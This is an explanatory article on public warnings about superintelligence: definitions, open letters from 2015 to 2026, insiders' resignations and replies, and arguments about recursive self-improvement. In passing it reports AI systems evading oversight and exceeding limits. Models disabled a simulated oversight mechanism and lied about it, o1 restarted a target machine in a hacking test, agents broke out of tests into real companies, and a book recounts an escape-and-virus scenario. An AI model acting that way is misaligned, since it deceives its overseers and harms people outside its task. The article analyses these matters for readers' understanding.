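# Public warnings about superintelligence and what present AI systems can do

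## What superintelligence means and how a warning can be checked

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that would be far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. No such system exists as of December 2026. For decades people discussed the idea mostly in popular books, workshops and internet forums, but it now appears in open letters, company plans and government policy. The people who discuss it disagree about whether to build it or prevent it from being built. Several heads of AI companies have signed a warning that AI could cause human extinction, and their companies are still building more capable systems.

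Warnings about superintelligence are hard to judge because nobody can examine a machine that does not exist. But readers can check parts of them, starting with what their terms mean.

### Superintelligence, AGI and the AI of today

Discussions of superintelligence usually start with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a paper by the British mathematician I. J. Good. Its abstract opens with the claim that human survival "depends on the early construction" of such a machine, so the paper was not chiefly a warning. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that would outdo even the cleverest person at "all the intellectual activities" people engage in. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good expected the first such machine to design better ones and set off an "intelligence explosion". This process is now called recursive self-improvement: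 AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the next round. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. The philosopher Chalmers (2010) quotes this passage in *The Singularity* but stops before the proviso, which appears in a longer extract on the e-book site Bookmate.

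The philosopher Nick Bostrom did the most to popularize the word "superintelligence". His 1990s paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* used it for an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including general wisdom and social skills. His 2014 book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, brought the idea to a wide readership. It similarly defined a superintelligent system as one that thinks far better than people do in "virtually all domains of interest". Both definitions require a system to far surpass people in nearly every field, so AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go but can do nothing else, does not qualify.

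Definitions agree less on how far a superintelligence must surpass people. Chalmers suggests that it should be at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Google DeepMind, compares the machine with whole organisations instead of individuals. Under its definition, a superintelligence would reliably outdo tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and would need perhaps a tenth of the time. A machine could meet Good's definition and fall well short of this one, so two people who expect the same machines can disagree about whether superintelligence is near.

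Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence. It means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary even more than those of superintelligence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to guide, requires AGI to equal or surpass people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues require only the level of the median person on most of them. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists that definition among many others, along with press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a very different one, AI systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. *Superintelligence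 Strategy* (2025) considers AGI too vague a goalpost for policy, since an AI system could threaten national security and still not count as AGI because it cannot fold clothes or drive a car.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models existing at a given time. An AI agent is a model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal with little human direction. Genewein and colleagues judge current models to be superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to be AGI. Researchers often call this uneven ability "jagged", meaning that a model is very strong at some tasks but weak at others that people find no harder. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues described systems that answered expert-level questions in mathematics and science yet struggled to count the objects in a picture. This unevenness makes it hard to treat human level as a single stage in AI progress. By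 the time an AI system has no weak spots left, it will be far better than people at many other tasks, so Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start.

### Alignment, loss of control and framing

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. It is difficult because developers train a model on examples and rewards, and cannot fully predict what it will learn. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent, though skilled, ignored it and went to the old spot because it had learned the wrong goal.

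Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term both for people gradually handing over control and for AI systems actively undermining it to pursue their own goals. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies AI risk, found that some writers use the term to mean a loss of reliable oversight, while others mean that no clear way back remains. It proposes three grades, namely deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. Some grading of this kind is useful because a speaker who uses one phrase for both a brief lapse and a permanent catastrophe can present evidence of the lapse as proof of the catastrophe.

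Framing is the choice of which problem, cause, responsible party and remedy a public statement stresses. A politician who describes AI as a race between countries draws attention to rivals and speed, while a campaigner who describes it as an unsafe product draws attention to the manufacturer and regulators. Both descriptions may be accurate, so checking the facts in a statement does not settle whether its framing is good.

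### Five claims in one warning

Someone who warns about superintelligence usually makes five claims. The first is that AI will have a certain ability. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules, provide evidence about this. The second is that AI will have that ability by a certain time, which can be judged from trends and past forecasts. The third is an assumption about how people would lose control, which can be compared with the observed behaviour of AI systems. The fourth is an estimate of how likely and how severe the outcome would be, and the likelihood rests largely on expert judgement. The fifth is a recommendation that somebody act. It depends on values as well as on the other four claims, so a person can accept those four and reject the recommendation.

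The best-known short warning about AI leaves much out. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the Statement on AI Risk. In its single sentence, the signers said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority", as should other dangers to whole societies, such as nuclear war and pandemics. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

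The signers wrote only "AI", without mentioning superintelligence or how capable a system would have to be. Only the press release specifies that the concern is "advanced, future AI systems". The signers gave no date. They also didn't describe how control would be lost, so the wording fits both an AI system that escapes its makers and one that a person uses as a weapon. They named the most severe outcome, extinction, but not its likelihood, and their warning suggests only that they thought the risk large enough to deserve attention. As a remedy they asked for a "global priority", which could mean anything from research grants to a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, went further in the press release and called for the same level of effort that the world has put into avoiding nuclear war.

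The statement was deliberately short. According to its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the statement was meant to "open up discussion". People who disagreed about what AI would be able to do, when, and how it could cause extinction could all sign it. But it is so general that almost no test result could count for or against it. It is good evidence that many experts took the risk seriously in 2023, but weak evidence about the risk itself.

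The press release's headline also frames the warning differently, putting the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". The signers said only that reducing the risk belongs among the same priorities; they did not compare the size of the risks. It helps to check a warning against the words that people actually signed.

### Three capability gaps

A capability gap is the difference between the abilities a warning or label attributes to AI and those that present systems have demonstrated. The term covers three situations that call for different responses.

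The most familiar gap is between the future system a warning describes and today's systems. Every warning about the future has such a gap, and it isn't a mistake in itself. Engineers who warn that a dam will fail in a flood have to explain how the water will rise, but they don't have to show that the dam is leaking now. Similarly, a person who warns about superintelligence has to explain how today's AI would develop into it.

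Another gap lies between what the public believes about present AI and what present AI does. This gap is an error, because people may credit a chatbot with abilities it lacks or may have missed a year of rapid progress. Surveys do not always separate this error from worry about the future. The 2023 press release cites a poll in which 61 percent of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future, but someone could give that answer with an accurate idea of the AI of 2023.

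The remaining gap is between an official label and what it names. Since September 2026, the US government has used "Super Intelligence" to mean what others call artificial intelligence, so a term for a hypothetical machine now covers ordinary software. This kind of gap can appear overnight without a change in any machine, so benchmarks cannot detect it. Finding it requires checking what officials mean by the term.

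### What counts as evidence

A weakness in present AI counts against a warning about future AI only if there is reason to expect the weakness to last. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, but failed on longer ones. This was out of date within months. Genewein and colleagues cite an AI-driven conversion of a program of some 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

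Strong capabilities in present AI systems do not prove the warning right either. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for a severe loss of control: AI systems must have sufficient capabilities, they must have a propensity to use them harmfully, and people must deploy them where they have the access and opportunity to do harm. A high benchmark score is evidence only about the first condition, and it may not be enough to establish even that, because an AI system would have to combine several abilities over a long time and against people trying to stop it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* also distinguishes evidence about component abilities from evidence that current systems can cause a full loss of control. Genewein and colleagues stress that even a superintelligent system would face physical and computational limits, so superintelligence would not make every feared outcome possible.

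Trends are better evidence than any single result, provided they measure what is in question. Genewein and colleagues combine three yearly growth rates. Each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing as the year before, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third. Together these give 11.25-fold yearly growth in "effective compute", which they round down to tenfold. Ten more years at that rate would multiply effective compute by 10 billion. How much ability would grow as a result is much less certain. If each gain in ability takes ten times the compute of the last, tenfold growth yields one such gain a year, which is steady progress rather than an explosion. If ability rises in proportion to compute, it also grows tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues do not claim to know which is closer to the truth, and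 they add that growth in finite systems tends to level off.

The time horizon is a more direct measure because it tracks what AI can do rather than what goes into it. It is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which evaluators predict an AI agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50 percent. Bengio and colleagues report that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It covers only tasks that evaluators can set and mark.

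Early signs of the behavior a warning depends on are a separate kind of evidence. If a warning depends on AI systems resisting oversight, small cases of resistance make it more credible, even when they do no harm. Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory tests in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. The tests show that models can behave this way when an instruction encourages it, but they provide little evidence of how often models would do so unprompted.

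Forecasts are useful when the forecaster names an event and a date, because others can then check them. Chalmers lists several such forecasts. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in 1996, expected runaway improvement by 2021. Both dates passed without the event, though Yudkowsky had dropped his estimate long before 2021. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, 2030, is still ahead. A missed date counts against the forecaster's method, but the event could still happen later. Chalmers himself argued for human-level AI "before long", which he defined as within centuries. That claim is easier to defend, but nobody alive today will be able to show that it is wrong.

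Governments cannot wait for every predicted date to pass before deciding what to do. Bengio and colleagues say officials face an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. When its scientific panel on AI released a preliminary report in July 2026, the United Nations (2026) said that governments were already making consequential decisions "under great uncertainty" and that safeguards could not keep pace with what AI can do.

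## What the public warnings say

The extinction statement of May 2023 is one of a series of public warnings about AI that began in 2015. Campaigners who want governments to ban superintelligence wrote some, and people who build AI for a living wrote others. The warnings share much of their vocabulary but call for very different things, and several of the best known never use the word "superintelligence".

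### The open letters of 2015 and March 2023

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Its signers included the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. They asked for more research into making capable AI reliable and useful, and their strongest sentence was "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter gave no date, described no catastrophe, and did not require companies that signed it to change their plans.

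The institute's second letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, came out in March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. Musk signed again, as did Yoshua Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. This time the signers asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. Because the signers named a threshold and a duration, anyone could check whether the companies complied. No leading company did, and Musk founded an AI company that year.

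The signers of the pause letter also claimed that the AI of the day was "becoming human-competitive at general tasks". They raised their larger fears as questions, such as whether people should risk losing control of civilisation.

### Superintelligence as a promise

Company leaders, meanwhile, were using "superintelligence" for something they intended to deliver. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described it as both a threat and a source of prosperity. In a February 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In *The Intelligence Age* (September 2024), he wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, which would be between 2030 and 2035 if "a few" means two to four. That essay was mainly about the prosperity it would bring.

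In his next essays, Altman moved from forecasting superintelligence, which he had once called the greatest threat to humanity, to presenting it as part of OpenAI's business plan. In *Reflections* (January 2025), he announced that OpenAI was starting to aim past AGI. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), he called OpenAI a "superintelligence research company" before anything else, and claimed that it had already built systems "smarter than people in many ways". He still acknowledged the danger, and wanted the industry to solve alignment first and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. The Marketing AI Institute, a training company, saw the essay and a reorganisation at Meta as signs that AI leaders were explicitly planning for systems far beyond any human.

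In *Personal Superintelligence*, a short note dated 30 July 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight". As evidence, he cited "glimpses" of Meta's AI systems improving themselves, slowly but, he said, undeniably. He promised everyone a superintelligence of their own that would know them well, help them reach their goals and make them better friends. People would probably use it through devices such as smart glasses. He contrasted this with unnamed rivals who, he said, want to automate all valuable work and leave people living on "a dole of its output". Two sentences of the note discuss safety. It appeared during a hiring campaign in which, according to VentureBeat, Meta was offering some researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

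Zuckerberg did not define superintelligence. Most of the uses he listed would need only a very good assistant, far short of the superintelligence that Bostrom defined. The word may therefore mean different things in Meta's note and in a campaigner's letter, though readers may assume it means the same in both.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on extinction

The most extreme warning is the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California. They mean the title literally, and argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

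Their argument starts with how companies make AI. Engineers set up a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well. They do not write a modern model's behaviour line by line, and nobody can tell from the numbers what the model is aiming at. The authors argue that training a model to succeed at long, difficult tasks also trains it to pursue goals persistently. Their example is OpenAI's model o1, which discovered during a 2024 hacking test that the computer it was supposed to attack was switched off. It found a way to start the computer and got the answer anyway.

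They also argue that training will produce goals different from the ones the trainers wanted. They compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar contains energy. People then invented sucralose, which is sweet but contains almost no energy. They say a superintelligence with unintended goals would have uses for the Earth's matter and energy but no particular reason to keep people alive, and that people would lose a conflict with it.

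*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, does not predict how a superintelligence would kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to a beginner playing chess against a champion, who cannot foresee the champion's moves but can foresee the result. The middle of the book tells a story in which an AI system escapes from its makers, acquires money and human helpers, and releases an engineered virus. They present this as one possible route among many. They also think engineers would have only one real attempt at building a superintelligence safely, because nobody would survive a failure to learn from it.

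They give no date. They propose a worldwide treaty to stop the development of more capable AI and put advanced chips under international monitoring. They suggest that owning more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without supervision should be illegal, and that states should be ready, as a last resort, to destroy a data centre that breaks the rules.

The thesis is a conditional claim that nobody can test safely. Researchers can test the early steps of the argument, though, because they concern present methods. If laboratories learned to read and set a model's goals reliably, the argument would lose its basis. The final steps rest on reasoning about a machine that does not exist, and few of the other signers and speakers share the authors' stated confidence in the conclusion.

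### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, a month after the book, the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which put the book's main demand in a form that far more people could sign. Its signers call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that companies can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

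The preamble to the demand cites many leading companies' stated goal of building, within the coming decade, an AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". That is close to Good's 1965 definition. The preamble then lists concerns this goal has raised, from economic obsolescence and the loss of civil liberties to national security and "even potential human extinction". A signer need not hold all of these concerns, so someone who fears mass unemployment can support the same ban as someone who expects human extinction.

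The 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence drew an unusual mixture of signers. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed the Duke and Duchess of Sussex beside Hinton and Steve Bannon, the former strategist to President Trump. The Daily Beast reported more than 2,000 signers on the first day, including Bengio and Wozniak. The Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 extinction statement, soon counted over 50,000, including five Nobel laureates and several religious leaders, and called them the broadest group ever to sign a letter on AI safety. By July 2026 the total was 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. Most signers are members of the public, so the total measures support for a ban and is little evidence of whether superintelligence is possible or near.

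The demand is stronger than a six-month pause because it has no end date and its conditions are hard to meet. Scientists would have to agree in advance that a kind of machine nobody has built will be safe. But it is weaker because the signers did not specify what separates superintelligence from the next frontier model, so a company could go on training more capable systems for years and maintain that none of them was superintelligent. The signers also did not say who should enforce the ban or judge whether a consensus existed.

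In its press release, the Future of Life Institute distinguished superintelligence from useful AI tools, which it said could help solve pressing problems. It blamed technology companies for pursuing superintelligence without guardrails or "broad public consent". On this view, the public should have a say in whether anyone builds superintelligence, whereas Zuckerberg's note left open only who would get to use it.

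### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI developers published a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a test and hacked into other companies.

The signers write that the leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". If that happens, they see "a real risk" that AI will improve faster than people can understand or control the resulting systems. Society may then need to buy time, but any company or country that slowed down alone would be at a competitive disadvantage, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone at once. The signers therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and legal tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

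The letter does not ask anyone to slow down now. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that it does not call for a stop or a pause, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described its purpose as building the means to slow AI "if it ever becomes necessary". The letter does not use the words "superintelligence" or "extinction". It would commit the US government to prepare, but it would not commit the companies to anything.

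SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signers on the first day, all from companies building frontier models. A copy of the list posted the same day in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has 867 names; the other 267 people signed anonymously. By the start of August, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, put the total at 1,324.

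This petition is unusual for the rank of its signers. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* lists Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and several of its co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. SpaceX's AI division, formerly Musk's xAI, was the one conspicuous absence. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter as companies. Mowshowitz also reproduces a rough tally, based on LinkedIn headcounts, in which 9.8 percent of staff at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google, including DeepMind, had signed by the first evening. The more than 90 percent at each company who had not signed may have disagreed, been cautious or lacked interest.

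The signatories held different views on slowing or stopping AI development. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan. Another OpenAI employee signed while opposing a stop and looking forward to "a pantheon of artificial superintelligences". Their colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". OpenAI's endorsement placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future". Altman was a little more direct on a podcast after the break-in. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying that companies "may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

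Mowshowitz defends the letter's vagueness as necessary to get so many senior people to sign. Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was less forgiving in a commentary that Mowshowitz quotes. He called the letter "decent by the standards of 2024" and praised its frank admission that AI progress might outrun human control. But he objected to the phrase "emerging risks". He thought readers would take it to mean the current trouble with models that escape their tests, while many signers meant the replacement of humanity. If he is right about the signers, the letter understates what they believe. It does give officials a request they can act on without first deciding how likely extinction is.

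### Coxon's resignation and the replies

Six weeks later, on 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and published a blunter warning in seven posts on X. Coxon, who worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Coxon also wrote that AI systems would "soon" be superhuman, able to "hack anything" and to acquire real power and resources.

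In the sentence newspapers quoted most, Coxon said that "the people building AI" think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that executives soften their language in public and admit their fear in private. This is testimony about his colleagues' beliefs, which could be wrong even if he reports them accurately. The word "could" also leaves open whether they consider extinction a remote possibility or the most likely outcome.

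Coxon explained why people who hold this belief keep working. He wrote that many at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake. Anthropic's staff, he wrote, understood it well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they felt they had to get there first. He was hopeful about agreements between US companies because the July break-in had made them more viable. He thought preventing a global race might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He ended by urging researchers at the labs to call for different conditions. A writer for Fortune (2026) complained that posts like these leave the public anxious and unsure what to do. That is fair for ordinary readers, but Coxon's request to his former colleagues was fairly concrete.

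According to Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI*, he told the *Wall Street Journal* that events could slip beyond effective human control by the end of 2027. He also denied that the warning was a marketing stunt. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, so he had little to gain from a higher valuation.

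Former AI employees had published similar warnings. Fortune (2026) counted at least four since 2023, from people more senior than Coxon. This time, current staff confirmed much of what Coxon had written. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and were "not clearly on track" to have one.

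Coxon's "the end of the decade" means about 2030, while Hubinger's "within the next decade" runs to 2036. Commentators who merged the two made Hubinger's estimate sound more urgent than it was. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* also points out that the estimate was his own, not the company's, and that nobody can measure the probability of an unprecedented event. His remark about the missing plan is better evidence, because he heads Anthropic's alignment research and knows its state at first hand.

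Hubinger's post was a warning about future models, not a claim that today's are plotting against anyone. In an earlier essay, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he judged most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" and explained that he was worried about future ones. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport supposes that the post was really about a narrow class of present systems, AI agents that run for days with hacking tools and no supervision, and concludes that companies could simply stop building those. That may be good advice about agents, but Newport's reading of Hubinger is doubtful, since Hubinger names superintelligence as the thing Anthropic cannot yet align.

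Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, replied in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, possibly in the next few years, and that more senior employees tend to be more worried. Separately, he wrote that existing systems "frequently severely misbehave". For example, models from several developers had recently hacked their way out of secure tests and into real companies, although nobody had asked them to. He wrote that developers can nudge a model towards better behaviour but cannot robustly align it, and that their plan, such as it is, is to make each generation of AI good enough at alignment to train the next. He added that many staff "desperately want to slow down". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, also reports that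 these incidents had shaken researchers inside the labs.

Amodei also agreed with Coxon about the danger, but he disagreed about the remedy. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) quotes him telling CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." A day earlier, Amodei had published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he worried about recursive self-improvement "including at Anthropic" but wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

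Amodei's language had shifted over the year. In a January 2026 essay, he called the arrival of powerful AI a "rite of passage" that was "both turbulent and inevitable" (reported in SiliconANGLE, 2026). He disliked the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024 but thought the world was considerably closer to real danger than it had been then. In June, he based his case in *Policy on the AI Exponential* on present systems. He wrote that AI models could hardly program four years earlier and now produced most of the code at the leading AI developers.

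### Two voices from Meta

On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, warned on X that superintelligence was arriving soon. Shortly before, Levent Alpoge of Anthropic had published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, worked out with the company's model Claude. *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Wang as saying that the atomic bomb was "a homework problem" by comparison.

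In *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, Giella (2026) quotes Wang as finding it hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", or over a system "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Both are extreme cases, and most people who expect superintelligence would probably agree with him about them. Wang gave no probability for either. His evidence about existing systems was milder. The New Indian Express' *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (2026) reports that he pointed to two years of progress in coding, cybersecurity and AI agents, which had made models useful in more and more areas. He did not explain how that progress would lead to a machine a thousand times more capable than people, but Kanchwala (2026), in *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To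 AI'*, identifies the link he had in mind as AI research that moves too fast for people to understand or monitor.

Wang asked his own industry to act in ways "meaningfully" different from its "default path" and denied that handing society over to AI was inevitable. He did not ask for a pause or a law. When a critic pressed him, he replied that Meta was investing more in safety every day and that Zuckerberg had urged all labs to spend most of their computing power on serving customers instead of recursive self-improvement.

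Three months earlier, in August 2026, Zuckerberg himself had taken a very different view in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He was surprised that AI developers' talk was "so filled with doom" and predicted that people would be using superintelligence within a few years. He accepted that humanity had to keep control of it, but thought the main danger was that a few people or institutions, or AI itself, would hold too much power. His remedy was to give superintelligence to everyone. He argued that the courts would become unfair if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, but fairer than they are now if everybody had one. Platformer, a technology newsletter, called the essay "facile" and "self-serving".

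Zuckerberg also wrote of a "cybersecurity superintelligence" and of learning assistants that are "superintelligent" at teaching. Each would be an expert in one field, like AlphaGo, and none would meet Wang's definition, which requires machines to be better than people "in every field". The two executives work for the same company and wrote within four months of each other, but they used the same word for a product that everyone should have and for a machine that people might be unable to control.

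### How the texts compare

The table compares the warnings with the five claims from the previous section, combining ability and date in one column. The last column lists what each author or group of signers claimed about AI that already existed.

| Text | Ability and date | How control is lost | Harm and likelihood | Demand | Claims about present AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research letter, January 2015 | More capable AI; no date | Not described | "Pitfalls"; no likelihood | More research | Progress in tasks such as translation |
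| Pause letter, March 2023 | Minds that might outsmart people; no date | Labs race to build systems they cannot understand | Loss of control of civilisation; no likelihood | Six-month pause above GPT-4 | "Human-competitive at general tasks" |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Not specified | Not described | Extinction; no likelihood | "Global priority" | None |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, September 2025 | Superintelligence; no date | Training produces goals nobody chose | Extinction, near certain if anyone builds it | Worldwide treaty, monitored chips | Makers cannot read or set a model's goals |
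| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | Superintelligence; companies aim for it within a decade | Not described | From job loss to extinction; no likelihood | Prohibition until two conditions hold | None |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Automated AI research, perhaps "close" | Progress outruns understanding | Systems beyond control; "a real risk" | Tools for slowing down later | None about abilities |
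| Coxon, September 2026 | Superhuman systems "soon" | Companies race and rush alignment | Builders think AI could kill everyone by about 2030 | Pacing agreements, perhaps a temporary ban | Fast progress; the July break-in |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Superintelligence; no date | No plan yet for alignment | Death of all humans; over 10 percent within ten years | None | None in his reply |
| Marks, September 2026 | Not specified; harm possible in a few years | Nobody can robustly align AI | Extinction or similar; no likelihood | Slow down | Frequent severe misbehaviour |
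| Wang, November 2026 | Superintelligence "soon" | Unconstrained self-improvement | Loss of control; no likelihood | Leave the "default path" | Gains in coding, cybersecurity and agents |

Only Hubinger gives a number, and only Yudkowsky and Soares claim near certainty. The two short statements with the most famous signers contain no claims about present AI. The pause letter, the book and the posts by Coxon, Marks and Wang do contain such claims. Marks's post is the easiest to check because it concerns incidents that companies have documented.

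The warnings called for research in 2015, a pause in 2023, a prohibition in 2025 and pacing in 2026. *Pacing the Frontier* asks for much less than the prohibition that preceded it, but it has the advantage that the people who would have to slow down signed it. The concern also narrowed. In 2023 the signers of the pause letter worried about models above a certain level of capability, however companies built them. By 2026 most insiders were worried about one process, AI that does AI research, which they could see beginning where they worked.

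The signatories have also shifted from outside critics towards insiders, though some insiders signed early. Hassabis signed in 2015, and the heads of three leading companies signed the extinction statement in 2023. More recently, hundreds of ordinary employees have signed a warning, and some of them now describe failings at their own companies. Their testimony deserves weight on matters they can observe, such as how much research AI already does, what unreleased models are like and whether a plan for alignment exists, but like outside critics, they have no observations about the chance that a future system will kill everyone.

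## The arguments for the warnings and the arguments against them

Most public warnings state a conclusion without the reasoning, since a letter meant for thousands of signatures has little room for it. The reasoning rests largely on two arguments. One is that AI could begin to improve itself and soon become far more capable than people. The other is that a very capable system would seek resources and resist correction almost regardless of its goal. People who expect human extinction usually rely on both. Someone would still control an AI that improved rapidly but stayed obedient, and the makers of a disobedient AI could probably switch it off if it were no more capable than they were.

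### Recursive self-improvement

I. J. Good thought that once a machine could design better machines than people can, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. His argument is weakest at this step, because machines might do all the research and still make slower progress each year if each improvement is harder to find than the last. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make this objection to Good directly in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In their models, even full automation of AI research does not guarantee that progress accelerates.

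*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest recent case for taking an explosion seriously. Its co-authors include Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper concentrates on software, because a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. AI systems would act as a research workforce that makes AI more capable or cheaper to run, which would enlarge the workforce, and so on.

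Chan and colleagues estimate how large this workforce could be. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) a day. On one set of research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though they allow that the number could be ten times lower or higher. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes, however, that an AI as good as a top researcher would need no more computing power to run than today's models.

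They also name four things that could slow the loop down. Ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and some steps take time. A large training run, for example, can last three months or more.

### A simple model of the feedback

Researchers often reduce the argument to one equation:

dI/dt = c·I^r

Here I is capability, t is time, c is a constant that sets the pace, and r is the return on research, which measures how strongly a gain in capability speeds up further gains. Ord (2026) examines the same equation, with different letters, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If r is exactly 1, doubling capability doubles the speed of progress, so every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

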